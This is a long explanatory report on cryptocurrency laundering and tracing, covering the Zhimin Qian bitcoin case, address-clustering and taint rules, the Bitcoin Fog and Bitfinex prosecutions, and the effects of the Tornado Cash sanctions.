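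For the £23.5 million house, Wen used Mishcon de Reya, a leading London law firm. British solicitors who handle property purchases have anti-money-laundering duties much like those of banks. When the solicitor asked about the odd plan for Wen to own the house alone and transfer it a year later, Wen said she didn't know the reason. A broker sold £850,000 worth of bitcoin in February 2018 and sent the money to the law firm as a deposit. The purchase then fell through because the seller wanted more money, not because of the checks.

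Source-of-funds checks mattered for the £12.5 million house. Qian claimed that she had mined her bitcoin and kept no records. The solicitor asked for the bitcoin addresses so that the firm could look up the coins' history on the ledger. Through Wen, Qian refused, stalled and then supplied the wrong addresses. When the firm finally received the right one, its history contradicted her claim to have mined the coins. A miner's coins are newly created and come from a few sources, but Qian's had come from hundreds, including exchanges.

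Wen's bank had also closed her account, and Citibank closed another after €276,000 had passed through it. In July 2018 Wen gave the broker almost £1 million in bitcoin for the purchase, and the court heard that he ran off with it. The Law Gazette credits the law firm's questions with catching Wen out, while the CPS also mentions her difficulty in converting enough bitcoin into pounds. Both explanations seem right, because the buyers needed a new broker after the first disappeared, and their property adviser would not engage one until the solicitor was satisfied.

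On 10 October 2018, thirteen months after Qian's arrival, a detective told Wen that he had frozen the £850,000. The attempt to buy a house had alerted the police, according to the CPS. Wen assumed that the law firm had reported her. The jury never heard exactly how the police found out, and the public may never know because such reports are confidential.

Police searched the Hampstead house three weeks later and a safe-deposit box the next day. Together they held the keys to more than 61,000 bitcoin, but detectives did not open the largest wallets until July 2021. Qian had vanished by then. Wen's first jury acquitted her of most charges in 2023, and a second convicted her of one in March 2024. Police arrested Qian the following month. A court sentenced her to 11 years and 8 months in November 2025, eight years after she first tried to spend the money in London.

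The courts have not yet decided who gets the coins. In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled that Chinese law governs the victims' claims, which improves the British government's chances of keeping the bitcoin, according to Law360's *Chinese Law To Govern Fraud Victims' £5B Bitcoin Claim*. EconoTimes' *Tianjin Court Accepts Petition Seeking Confiscation of 61,896 Bitcoin (BTC) in Britain* (2026) reports that a court in Tianjin has accepted a request to confiscate 61,896 bitcoin. At $45,000 each, those are worth about $2.8 billion.

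### Whom the checks catch

A common objection is that the checks catch careless criminals, miss competent ones and burden everyone else. The Qian case gives this objection considerable support. Her story about mining was a poor choice because the ledger could disprove it, and a buyer whose story fitted the ledger might have got the house.

A source-of-wealth form does little good if the person collecting it wants the deal to go through. Qian and Wen also did better elsewhere. In 2019, after the raids, Wen turned to a broker with companies in Switzerland and Dubai. Southwark Crown Court's *Rex v Jian Wen* (2024) records that she had to fill in KYC forms about the source of her wealth, and that the judge thought she wanted someone who "would not ask too many questions". The broker offered to help with the answers: "What is the real source and I will think of something." Wen bought two apartments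 in Dubai, together worth more than £500,000, and both were sold within a year. At Qian's sentencing, the same judge called this a successful conversion of criminal property.

Even a big exchange did not prevent a later conversion. In early 2024 Qian sent 67.7 bitcoin, worth about £2.8 million, to an associate, Seng Hok Ling. He moved them to Binance and within days was converting them into other cryptocurrencies and then into pounds, Emirati dirhams and Hong Kong and Singapore dollars. The pair were exposed when 8.2 bitcoin moved from a wallet that had been idle for five years to an exchange account in Ling's own name. Police were still watching that wallet, Southwark Crown Court heard, and arrested both in April. Identity checks did not stop the conversion, but they helped investigators find the people behind it, a benefit that the objection leaves out.

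The checks also burden honest customers. Suppose that one in 1,000 customers with large deposits is a launderer, and that an exchange's checks flag 90% of launderers and 2% of everyone else. Among 100,000 such customers, the exchange would flag 90 launderers and 1,998 honest people, so about 96% of those flagged would be honest. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds whenever launderers are rare. Most of the honest customers could presumably clear themselves with documents. Early buyers who dealt in cash or used exchanges that have since disappeared would find this hardest. An honest miner without records is better off than Qian was, because the ledger would support the miner's story.

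The best argument for the checks is that criminals' money passes through few places. Analysts who traced the proceeds of crime on Tron in 2025 grouped the known addresses for each crime and followed the money until it reached a service they could identify. They found that about 80% of the money from scams went to exchanges, and that two of them, HTX and Binance, took half of the total. Exchanges also received about 77% of the proceeds of drug trafficking, 77% of terrorist funds and 61% of the proceeds of human trafficking. A few firms that check their customers well could therefore obstruct much of this traffic.

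On Ethereum, by contrast, only about 10% of scam money went to exchanges, while 31% went to programs that swap tokens without an identity check and 20% went to mixers. But the analysts stopped tracing at the first service they recognised, and someone who has swapped tokens or used a mixer still has only tokens. These figures therefore describe an intermediate step more than the final cash-out. The Tron figures depend on which addresses the analysts had already labelled. Exchanges are easier to recognise than private brokers, so the true share going to exchanges on Tron may be lower.

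The same concentration is also evidence against the checks' effectiveness. HTX and Binance are well known, and criminals would be unlikely to keep sending money to exchanges that usually confiscated it. Many criminals probably use accounts that other people opened with genuine documents. These accounts pass identity checks, so the exchange has to notice that the deposits make no sense for the named account holder.

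Unexplained wealth is much easier to spot when the sums are large. A few thousand dollars a month looks like a salary, but a buyer who recently worked in a takeaway has to explain £12.5 million for a house. Wen and Ling went to prison for converting about 184 bitcoin, roughly a quarter of one percent of what Qian had brought to Britain. Qian and Wen spent more than that, including on rent, travel and jewellery, and Qian was holding on to bitcoin partly because she expected the price to rise. Still, when police first searched her home, after a year of lavish spending and attempts to buy property, she had 71,417 bitcoin, slightly more than when she arrived.

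## Tracing coins on a public ledger

A law firm disproved Zhimin Qian's story about mining after looking up one correct address. To identify the person behind an address, analysts group addresses that seem to have the same owner, link the group to a name and follow the money to other groups. The grouping relies on assumptions about how people and their wallets usually behave, so it is sometimes wrong.

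### Which addresses have the same owner

When Alice bought Bob's watch, she spent a 1-bitcoin coin from an old address, A. Bob got 0.2 bitcoin, and the 0.7999 in change went to a new address of hers, C. Suppose a client then pays her another 0.3 bitcoin at A, and she wants to buy something else for 1 bitcoin. Neither sum is enough, so her wallet spends both in one transaction, which needs a signature from each address's private key. People rarely share private keys, so an analyst will conclude that A and C have the same owner, an inference known as the common-input rule. If a later transaction combines coins from C and a third address, D, the analyst will put A, C and D in one group, called a cluster.

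The rule cannot link addresses that nobody has spent from together. Before Alice's second purchase, an analyst would have needed the change-address rule to guess which address received her change. Wallets usually create a fresh address for change, while shops often reuse theirs. If Bob's address had received payments before and C had never appeared on the ledger, C was probably the change. The amounts also support this, since 0.2 looks like a price and 0.7999 like a remainder.

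*A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn, Pomarole and colleagues, 2013) combined the two rules, and later work on clustering mostly starts from that combination. Nakamoto had mentioned the weakness behind the common-input rule in 2008, and several researchers had already used the rule. The change-address rule was new in this form. It counts an output as change only if its address has never appeared before and every other output goes to an address that has. The rule skips miners' rewards and any transaction that sends money back to one of its own input addresses.

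The common-input rule fails when strangers build a transaction together. In a CoinJoin, Alice, Bob and Carol might each contribute a coin and sign only for their own, and the rule would treat them as one person. The change-address rule fails more easily. If Alice's wallet sends her change to another address she has used before, and Bob gives her a fresh address for the payment, the rule assigns Bob's address to Alice and attributes everything he later does with that money to her.

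Even so, the common-input rule works surprisingly well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (Harrigan and Fretter, 2016) studies Bitcoin's first seven years to explain why, measuring how often people reuse addresses and how clusters merge. Alice's client caused both address reuse and a cluster merge by paying her at an old address.

### How one deposit names a whole cluster

A cluster has no name until somebody links one of its addresses to a real-world owner. Meiklejohn and colleagues did this by making 344 transactions with exchanges, gambling sites, mining pools and shops, and noting which addresses the businesses used. This identified the owners of 1,070 addresses. Clustering then let them name the owners of more than 1.8 million of the about 12 million addresses on the ledger at the time.

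This method identifies businesses, but investigators usually need a business's records to identify a private person. Suppose Alice opens an account at an exchange, shows her passport and deposits a little bitcoin from the cluster that contains A and C. Investigators can subpoena the exchange to learn whose deposit it was. They can then link her to the whole cluster, including the payment for the watch she bought before she had the account.

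The trail on the ledger generally ends at the exchange because the exchange pools its customers' coins. The next payment out of its wallet is probably somebody else's money, and only its internal records show what Alice did with hers. Meiklejohn and colleagues therefore define the controller of an address as whoever is expected to make its transactions, even if someone else owns the money.

The researchers tried the method on seven thefts and followed coins from six of them to known exchanges. A thief who took 3,171 bitcoin from the gambling site Betcoin in April 2012 did not move them until the following March, when the price was soaring. The thief then made a series of small payments, each time sending the rest to a new change address. Within 20 such steps the researchers had seen payments to two exchanges, and they traced 374 bitcoin to exchanges in all. They never learned the thief's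 name, but an agency with subpoena power could have asked the exchanges for it. They had much less success with thieves who moved coins in more complicated ways, and they conceded that anyone trying to defeat the change-address rule could probably do so.

### How much of a payment is stolen

Coins become harder to trace when stolen and legitimate ones are mixed in one wallet. If 10 stolen bitcoin are added to 30 clean ones and the owner then sends 20 to an exchange, an analyst has to decide how many of those 20 to count as stolen. Analysts call the stolen share the taint and have three common ways to assign it.

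Under the strictest rule, often called "poison", any contact with stolen coins taints the whole amount. The proportional rule, or "haircut", gives every coin in the pool the average taint:

taint = stolen coins ÷ all coins = 10 ÷ 40 = 25%

The last rule, first-in-first-out, assumes coins leave in the order they arrived. English law has long applied it to money in bank accounts, under an 1816 judgment known as Clayton's Case.

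| Rule | Tainted coins among the 20 paid out | Tainted coins among the 20 left |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 20 | 20 |
| Proportional | 5 | 5 |
| First-in-first-out, stolen coins arrived first | 10 | 0 |
| First-in-first-out, clean coins arrived first | 0 | 10 |

The strictest rule has turned 10 stolen coins into 40 tainted ones, and if everybody applied it for long enough, a large part of all bitcoin would be tainted. Nobody can refuse an incoming payment, so a thief could also send an honest person a few cents' worth of stolen bitcoin, which would taint that person's next large transaction if that transaction includes it. The proportional rule keeps the total at 10 but spreads it across more coins with each mixture, so after a few more mixtures nearly every coin is slightly tainted. First-in-first-out avoids both problems, but its result depends on the order in which the coins happened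 to arrive.

No experiment could show which rule is correct, because the ledger records amounts and doesn't mark individual coins within a pool. The choice of rule is a convention that determines who bears the loss. Möser, Böhme and Breuker pointed out that if everyone who accepts bitcoin observed blacklists, ordinary recipients would also have to screen incoming payments. An exchange that sees a high score may ask for documents or refuse the deposit, so the same 20 coins could pass at one exchange and fail at another that uses a different rule.

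### Small errors and giant clusters

Mistakes in the clustering carry over into taint scores. The first version of Meiklejohn and colleagues' change-address rule identified more than 4 million change addresses. Of these, 13% later received another payment, which suggests an error because a one-time change address shouldn't be reused. Many of these payments didn't indicate a mistake, because a popular gambling site paid winnings back to the address that had placed the bet. Allowing for this reduced the apparent error rate to 1%, and waiting a week before labelling an address reduced it to 0.17%.

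The researchers still got one cluster of 1.6 million keys that combined the exchange Mt. Gox, the drug market Silk Road and several other businesses. A single false link merges everything on either side of it, so a few can combine the keys of many unrelated owners. The researchers had to add further exceptions and remove some links by hand.

In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021), Möser and Narayanan tested the change-address rule on a much larger scale. After filtering, they had 35.26 million payments in which later spending had revealed the change, as Alice's second purchase did when it used A and C together. They tried 26 clues for identifying the change, such as round amounts and technical features of the wallet software. Most of the clues were rarely wrong but applied to only 10% to 30% of payments. A machine-learning model that combined them found 82% of the change outputs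 while wrongly labelling 0.06% of the others. At the same error rate, counting the clues for each output found about 39%.

The researchers then applied the model to about 310 million payments whose change was unknown, using a stricter setting meant to mislabel only 0.044% of them. At that rate, about 136,000 links would have been false. That was enough to produce a cluster of 223.9 million addresses, which included 113 of the 273 businesses and other entities whose addresses the researchers could check. They largely fixed this by not merging two clusters when one appeared to be paying the other, which left only seven cases of wrongly merged businesses. With an error rate of 1%, there were 60 such cases even with this safeguard.

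These are the best public figures for Bitcoin among those discussed here, but the known answers came from the common-input rule, so the test could not catch that rule's errors. Tests against independently known owners are rare. Möser and Narayanan knew of one earlier study with such data, from 2015, which used a flaw in some wallet software to obtain the addresses of 37,585 wallets. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite another, in which clustering correctly classified 40% of the users in a simulated Bitcoin economy where the researchers knew every owner. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) also found giant clusters on that blockchain, probably the result of false links.

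Missed links between addresses can also make estimates too low. When Möser and Narayanan improved their clustering, their estimate of the amount sent from 15 darknet markets to exchanges rose from 823,839 to 937,330 bitcoin. Published totals of criminal money, including estimates of how much of it goes to exchanges, can therefore change by more than a tenth when only the clustering method changes.

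### The challenge to Chainalysis in the Sterlingov trial

Commercial firms have better data than academics, including addresses that exchanges share with them, but they publish much less about their accuracy. The best public look at one of their products came from the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov for running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer. Prosecutors relied partly on Reactor, a program from the analytics company Chainalysis that had attributed more than 900,000 addresses to the mixer.

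*When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) explains that Reactor uses the common-input rule, rules based on how a particular service operates, and outside information such as leaked data and court documents. The defence argued that nobody had peer-reviewed the program and that its false-positive rate was unknown. The defence's expert, Jonelle Still of the rival company CipherTrace, called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and the investigation "massively incomplete" in a 41-page report (Fortune, 2024).

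In February 2024 Judge Randolph Moss allowed the Reactor evidence. Chainalysis did not record how often Reactor was wrong, so he relied on other signs of its reliability. The FBI had made undercover payments through Bitcoin Fog and traced five of its addresses by hand, and Reactor had identified four of the five. Ms. Still agreed that the common-input rule was highly reliable, but she called the rules based on a service's habits error-prone. The judge gave that criticism little weight because her employer was developing a competing version. A witness from Chainalysis said she knew of no false positives.

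The most precise figure came from another case, in which a cooperating defendant reviewed addresses that Reactor had clustered and found 99.9146% of them correct, according to Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). That is about one wrong address in 1,200. At the same rate, around 770 of the addresses attributed to Bitcoin Fog would be wrong. But one person's review of one set of addresses is weak evidence of Reactor's accuracy on other services, particularly those that use CoinJoin. An expert who has never noticed a false positive could also easily have missed some, because nobody ever confirms the true owner of most addresses.

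The tracing evidence seems good enough for how the court used it. Prosecutors also had forum posts, internet connection records and material found in Sterlingov's possession, and his pretrial testimony confirmed some of the links between Bitcoin Fog and his accounts. Tracing would be much weaker support for freezing a stranger's savings on the basis of one score.

Chainalysis and the authorities have a reason to keep their tracing methods secret. In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, the court described a "cat-and-mouse game" in which each disclosure helps people avoid the methods. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from measuring the methods' errors. An independent test on addresses with known owners could report an error rate without revealing the methods, but the court didn't require one.

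A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and he was sentenced to twelve and a half years. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction on 25 September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*. The appeal hearing had mainly concerned whether the service operated in Washington, as Index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog Appeal Tests DOJ Theory That Global Crypto Services Fall Under* reported.

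### Software that follows stolen money

Bitcoin's rules for change do not apply to Ethereum, where accounts have balances and a payer needs no change. Tracing on Ethereum is difficult because thieves swap tokens through automated programs, and one swap can set off a confusing number of transfers. After the 2021 theft of $130 million from the lending service Cream Finance, a single transaction that exchanged one asset for another triggered 134 internal steps and nine token transfers among seven addresses.

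*Tracing the Shadows* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AMLGuard, a program for recognising what such transactions accomplish. It starts from a thief's known address and draws a graph of the transfers in each transaction. Fixed rules identify common operations, such as swaps and loans. For the rest, the program retrieves similar transactions from a library and uses a large language model to infer the most plausible meaning. When money goes through a bridge, which locks assets on one blockchain and releases equivalent ones on another, AMLGuard reads the destination from the instructions sent to the bridge and continues tracing there.

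The tracing method was tested on 82 real laundering cases worth more than $1 billion. In the 63 cases that stayed on one blockchain, 94.4% of the final destinations it reported were correct, and it found 94.1% of the actual destinations. In the 19 cases that crossed between blockchains, the figures were 87.6% and 93.8%. Changing blockchains therefore offers much less protection than it once did, at least in cases like these.

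A user has to give AMLGuard the starting point of the stolen money, and the tool does not trace money beyond a mixer. The destination it reports is usually an exchange, which still has to supply the account holder's name. In cases that crossed blockchains, about one in eight reported destinations was wrong, so a person should check the result before anyone freezes an account.

Laundering is harder to find without a known theft to start from. *MPOCryptoML* (Samadi, Dong and Xia, 2025) ranks accounts by how suspicious their transfers look. It looks for patterns such as many accounts paying into one, or one account collecting money and quickly scattering it. On three public datasets, including one of transactions through the Wormhole bridge, it improved on seven earlier methods by up to 9.13% in precision (the share of flagged accounts that are bad) and up to 10.16% in recall (the share of bad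 accounts that it flags). But exchanges and payroll services also collect and scatter money, so a high rank is at most a reason to look more closely.

### The Bitfinex theft

In August 2016 Ilya Lichtenstein, a technology entrepreneur, broke into Bitfinex, a large exchange, and approved more than 2,000 transfers out of its wallets. The transfers totaled 119,754 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million. Lichtenstein lived in New York with Heather Morgan, whom he later married. Investigators took more than five years to arrest them.

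The stolen coins were famous, and anyone could watch the wallet that held them. By early 2022, about 25,000 coins had left it and about 94,000 remained, even though their price had risen more than sixtyfold.

Most of the coins that left had not become spendable money either. After the arrests, the US government seized about $475 million more in assets connected with the theft, equal to about 16,000 coins at the August 2023 price of about $29,000 per bitcoin. That suggests the couple had spent, lost or hidden the equivalent of roughly 9,000 coins, less than a tenth of what Lichtenstein stole. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, because the seized assets were not all bitcoin and their value changed over time. Any coins the couple sold in early 2017 would have brought in only about $1,000 each.

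A tax investigator's sworn statement, filed with the charges in February 2022, describes how investigators traced the coins to the couple. Some of the coins went through AlphaBay, a darknet market, in early 2017 and then to exchange accounts in invented names. AlphaBay pooled its users' money, which should have hidden which deposits matched which withdrawals. But police shut the market down that July, and its records probably helped investigators match them. One exchange asked the supposed owners of several accounts to verify their identities, but they abandoned the money instead.

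Other coins reached accounts in the couple's real names. Exchanges asked about these as well, and Morgan told one that her cryptocurrency was a gift from her boyfriend. Investigators also traced some of the money to a $500 Walmart gift card, which someone used in Morgan's name for deliveries to the couple's home.

That was enough to identify suspects, but agents still could not move the 94,000 bitcoin. They used a search warrant to obtain the contents of Lichtenstein's online storage account, which included a spreadsheet of exchange accounts and an encrypted file. At the end of January 2022 they opened the file and found about 2,000 addresses with their private keys. The government moved the coins, then worth about $3.6 billion, and arrested the couple a week later.

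Both pleaded guilty in August 2023, when Lichtenstein admitted that he had carried out the hack. He received five years in prison and Morgan 18 months. Lichtenstein, a former Bitcoin Fog customer, also testified for the prosecution at Sterlingov's trial. In January 2025 a judge ordered that about 94,600 bitcoin, then worth more than $9 billion, be returned to Bitfinex.

The authorities succeeded in this case, and cases in which nobody was caught leave no court record. Lichtenstein was also a capable hacker who made a basic mistake with his keys. If he had kept them only in his head, investigators could still have found him, but they might never have recovered the coins. The ledger did make the money hard to use for more than five years, even while no outsider knew who had it.

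### Old payments and new methods

When Lichtenstein sent coins through AlphaBay, nobody outside the market could easily match them with the coins that came out. A few months later, the police had the market's records, and he could not undo or reroute the payments he had already made.

Möser and Narayanan's data show the same effect in 35.26 million payments. In each one, it was not yet known which output was the change when the payment was made, but a later transaction revealed it. Many of the clues they used also depend on later transactions. If Alice's wallet software builds transactions in an unusual way, an analyst can wait until both outputs from the watch purchase are spent and see which new transaction is built the same way. The Patoshi pattern, a trace that one machine left in many of Bitcoin's earliest blocks, is another fingerprint that researchers noticed only years later.

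Some parts of tracing get harder over time. Round amounts have become a weaker clue as fewer people pay in round numbers, and exchanges close, lose records or delete them. A better method applied to a payment from 2012 may produce a larger cluster of addresses without identifying its owner, though a leak, a seized computer or a new deposit can reveal the name decades later.

A holder who wants to stay hidden also has to be careful about new transactions, because each one can expose earlier ones. Meiklejohn and colleagues had the most trouble following a thief who had stolen 3,257 bitcoin with malicious software and left 2,857 of them unmoved.

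## Mixers and the sanctions against them

AlphaBay's common pool hid the path of Ilya Lichtenstein's stolen coins for a while. A mixer pools many users' coins for exactly that purpose.

Suppose Alice puts her 0.7999 bitcoin into a mixer and takes it out a month later at a new address. Anyone can still see the deposit's size, date and source address. They can also see the withdrawal, and usually that it came from a mixer. The mixer hides only the link between the two, which is easy to guess if nobody else deposited 0.7999 bitcoin. Many mixers therefore handle only fixed amounts, so that deposits look alike. This fits what Sarkhosh and colleagues describe as "set anonymity", in which an observer knows that the user belongs to a certain group but not which member it is.

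### Mixers with and without an operator

The operator of the oldest kind of mixer takes custody of users' coins and later pays the users back from a common pool. The operator can steal the coins, and may keep a list of who received what. Such a mixer hides users from the public but not from the operator, or from police who seize the operator's records. Bitcoin Fog, Roman Sterlingov's service, worked this way.

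Other mixers never hold the coins. Some organise CoinJoins, the joint transactions that can defeat the common-input rule. Tornado Cash, which started in 2019, runs without an operator. It is a set of smart contracts, programs stored on a blockchain that run automatically when someone calls them. Each of its main pools on Ethereum takes deposits of one size: 0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether (Ethereum's own currency). In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change these programs. According to *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, nobody could then interfere with them without changing Ethereum itself.

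No clerk keeps track of who deposited what, so the program uses a zero-knowledge proof to tell depositors from thieves. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Bob is colour-blind, and Alice wants to convince him that two balls have different colours without telling him which is red. Bob puts the balls behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Alice tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Bob can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

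In Tornado Cash, each deposit comes with the fingerprint of a secret number that only the depositor knows. The program keeps a public list of these fingerprints. To withdraw, a user proves that they know the secret behind one fingerprint on the list, without showing which one. They must also publish a second fingerprint, calculated from the same secret in a different way, and the program prevents double withdrawals by rejecting any second fingerprint that has already been used. Outsiders can't match the second fingerprint to the first.

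So there are no records for the police to seize. But the proof hides the link between a deposit and a withdrawal only inside the program, and people can still reveal it in other ways, such as by withdrawing to the address they deposited from.

### How big the crowd really is

A user's anonymity set is the group in which they hide. Brownworth and colleagues explain it with a pool of 1-ether deposits. If Charlie made the only deposit, any withdrawal must be his. If 1,000 people each made one deposit, a given withdrawal has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being his.

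That count is misleading when some people deposit much more than others. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, corrects for this:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that person i is behind a given withdrawal, and the sum runs over everyone who made a deposit. H is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. The effective size of the anonymity set is 2^H, the number of equally likely owners that would give the same uncertainty. For 1,000 people with one deposit each, H is log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, and the effective size is 1,000.

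Now suppose that the pool still has 1,000 equal deposits, but one rich holder made 600 of them and 400 other people made one each. An analyst may well know this, because the public ledger shows where coins came from right up to the moment they enter the pool. The entropy is then

H = 0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 400 × 0.001 × log₂(1,000) = 0.44 + 3.99 ≈ 4.4 bits

Although 401 people used the pool, it hides the holder only as well as a pool with about 21 owners would. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of the pool.

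| Deposits by the largest holder | Deposits by others, one each | Entropy in bits | Effective number of owners | Chance that a given withdrawal is the largest holder's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 10.0 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 900 | 9.3 | 631 | 10% |
| 600 | 400 | 4.4 | about 21 | 60% |
| 900 | 100 | 1.1 | about 2 | 90% |

Even 21 overstates how well the rich holder is hidden. Most of the 4.4 bits come from uncertainty about which of the 400 small depositors made a withdrawal when the holder didn't. An investigator who guesses that any given withdrawal is the rich holder's will be right 60% of the time.

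The figure also applies to only one withdrawal, which is a 600th of what the holder put in. Buying a house with the money means combining many withdrawals. Nobody else in this pool made more than one deposit, so a person who spends even two withdrawals in one payment must be the rich holder. Real pools have a milder form of the same problem, because the more money somebody gathers after mixing, the fewer depositors could have put that much in.

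The more money a billionaire wants to hide in a mixer, the more deposits the mixer needs from other people. For each withdrawal to have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being theirs, someone with 600 deposits would need 599,400 deposits from others. Before the US sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, its ether pools together received an average of 1,184 deposits a week. At that rate, collecting enough would have taken nearly ten years, even if every deposit had gone into the same pool and nobody had withdrawn anything.

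Bitcoin's mixers are also small next to its largest fortunes. More than 80,000 bitcoin passed through the two concealment services of Samourai Wallet, a mixing app, from 2017 onwards, according to the IRS's *Founders of Samourai Wallet cryptocurrency mixing service sentenced* (2025). Galaxy's client sold about that many in a single month. Satoshi Nakamoto's estimated holding of 1,023,352 bitcoin is nearly 13 times as large. If Nakamoto had put all of those coins through the same services, they would have made up more than 90% of the total. Even flawless cryptography would not help, because there would be too few other users' coins to hide them among.

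A holder who does find a big enough crowd still has to sell the coins. Suppose Carol, who wanted to sell 100 bitcoin for her company, had mixed them first. The exchange would see that they came from a mixer, and its analytics software might count that as taint. The exchange would then ask where the coins had been before, which the mixer hides. If Carol had kept evidence of her deposits, she could show the exchange the coins' history without making it public. That might suit an honest owner, but a thief would have to admit to the theft, and Nakamoto would have to give up the pseudonym.

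### Sanctions, rulings and prosecutions

On 8 August 2022 OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. According to Ledger Insights' *NY Fed paper*, OFAC alleged that people had used the mixer to launder more than $7 billion, including at least $455 million stolen on behalf of North Korea. Brownworth and colleagues say this was the first time the US had sanctioned a smart contract that runs without a custodian. Earlier targets had been countries, companies and people, all of whom could respond to the pressure.

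Six Tornado Cash users sued over the sanctions. They lost in a Texas district court in August 2023 but won on appeal on 26 November 2024, in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit's *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024). The law behind the sanctions lets the government block foreign "property", and the judges decided that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property. Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains that nobody can own the programs because nobody can keep anyone else from using them. Alice's coins would count as property under this test, since she can keep other people from spending them.

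The ruling was narrow. Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024) points out that the users had sued only over the Tornado Cash programs that nobody could change, not the ones that somebody still could. The reasoning would not protect a service like Bitcoin Fog, because its operator holds coins and runs servers, which are plainly property. In March 2025 the government went further than the judges had required and took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list entirely. BlockEden.xyz (2026) describes the removal as part of a wider change in US policy.

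Prosecutors could still pursue the people who had built mixers. In August 2025 a Manhattan jury convicted Roman Storm, who helped design Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Storm then asked the judge to overturn the conviction. The case raises the question of whether someone can be a money transmitter under the law if they never hold the money and cannot stop its transfer.

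The founders of Samourai Wallet, Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, pleaded guilty to a similar conspiracy in the summer of 2025. Their app's mixing service, Whirlpool, arranged transactions among groups of users, and a second service added steps between a sender and a recipient. In November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the maximum for the offence, and Hill to four. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Mixer Co-Founder Gets Four Years in Money-Laundering Case* (2025) called the case one of the rare cryptocurrency prosecutions under the Trump administration.

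The evidence of what the two men knew was unusually strong. According to the IRS, Hill recommended Whirlpool on a darknet forum to someone who wanted to clean "dirty" bitcoin. Rodriguez publicly encouraged the hackers of a social media platform to send their proceeds to Whirlpool, and in a private message he described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin." The case is therefore of little use for judging developers who publish a mixer but never solicit criminals.

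The Samourai case provides a rare figure for how much of a mixer's business was criminal. The government traced about $237 million in criminal proceeds through Samourai, which is at most 12% of the more than $2 billion the mixer handled. The real share may be higher, since investigators could count only what they managed to trace through services built to prevent tracing. The founders earned a little over $6 million in fees and gave it all up.

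The government's general policy on mixers has softened since then. In a March 2026 report to Congress, the U.S. Treasury (2026) acknowledged that law-abiding people may use mixers for privacy. The same report calls mixers and similar tools "often central" to laundering schemes, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Treasury Outlines Innovation Roadmap for Countering Illicit Finance in Digital Assets* (2026). FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Convertible Virtual Currency Mixing* (2023) would have required American financial firms to record and report transactions that involved mixing. FinCEN (2026) withdrew the proposal on 5 October. American exchanges must still report suspicious activity, and they can still refuse mixed coins.

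### What the sanctions did to Tornado Cash

For two and a half years, the US government used sanctions to try to stop people from using Tornado Cash, a program it could not shut down. To measure how well this worked, Brownworth and colleagues collected every deposit and withdrawal in the program's active ether pools from January 2020 to December 2023 and compared weekly averages before and after the sanctions were announced.

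| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses receiving withdrawals | 439 | 163 | −63% |

The announcement also surprised traders. TORN, a token whose owners vote on how Tornado Cash is run, reached a local peak the day before and lost about 60% of its value within days. It did not recover during the period studied.

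This compares activity before and after the sanctions, with no similar unsanctioned mixer as a control, so some of the decline might have happened anyway. But activity dropped abruptly when the sanctions took effect and stayed low for more than a year, so they very probably caused most of the decline. How they caused it is less clear. Tornado Cash's main websites went offline, which made the programs harder to use, and some exchanges began blocking transactions that involved its addresses. Users may have feared ending up with coins they couldn't sell more than they feared the law. Many foreigners were also free to keep using the mixer, so use would not have fallen to zero even if everyone had obeyed the sanctions.

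The amount of money waiting in the pools dropped at first as people rushed to withdraw, then grew again as deposits slowly outpaced withdrawals. On average, the 0.1-ether pool held about 1,540 more deposits after the sanctions than before, the 1-ether pool 575 more and the 10-ether pool 163 more, while the 100-ether pool held 43 fewer. The earlier averages include the months when the pools were new and fairly empty, which exaggerates the growth, but the study also finds that the pools returned to levels near or above their earlier peaks.

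Brownworth and colleagues conclude that Tornado Cash could still work, but that it offered less privacy than before. Both can be true because a pool with more deposits from fewer people might hide its users less well by the entropy measure. The change was worst for the rich, who need the 100-ether pool most. At the new rate of 307 deposits a week, the crowd of 599,400 deposits would take more than 37 years to accumulate.

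The study also covered builders, the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks. After the sanctions, the share of blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions rose for a year. Then in August 2023 the district court ruled for the Treasury, and builders responsible for 89% of blocks stopped including such transactions. Among the twelve large builders in the study, Titan Builder alone handled nearly all that remained. The overall share of blocks with these transactions fell too, though that result is statistically weak. Payments still got through but depended on very few firms. The timing suggests that many builders had been waiting to see whether the sanctions were legal.

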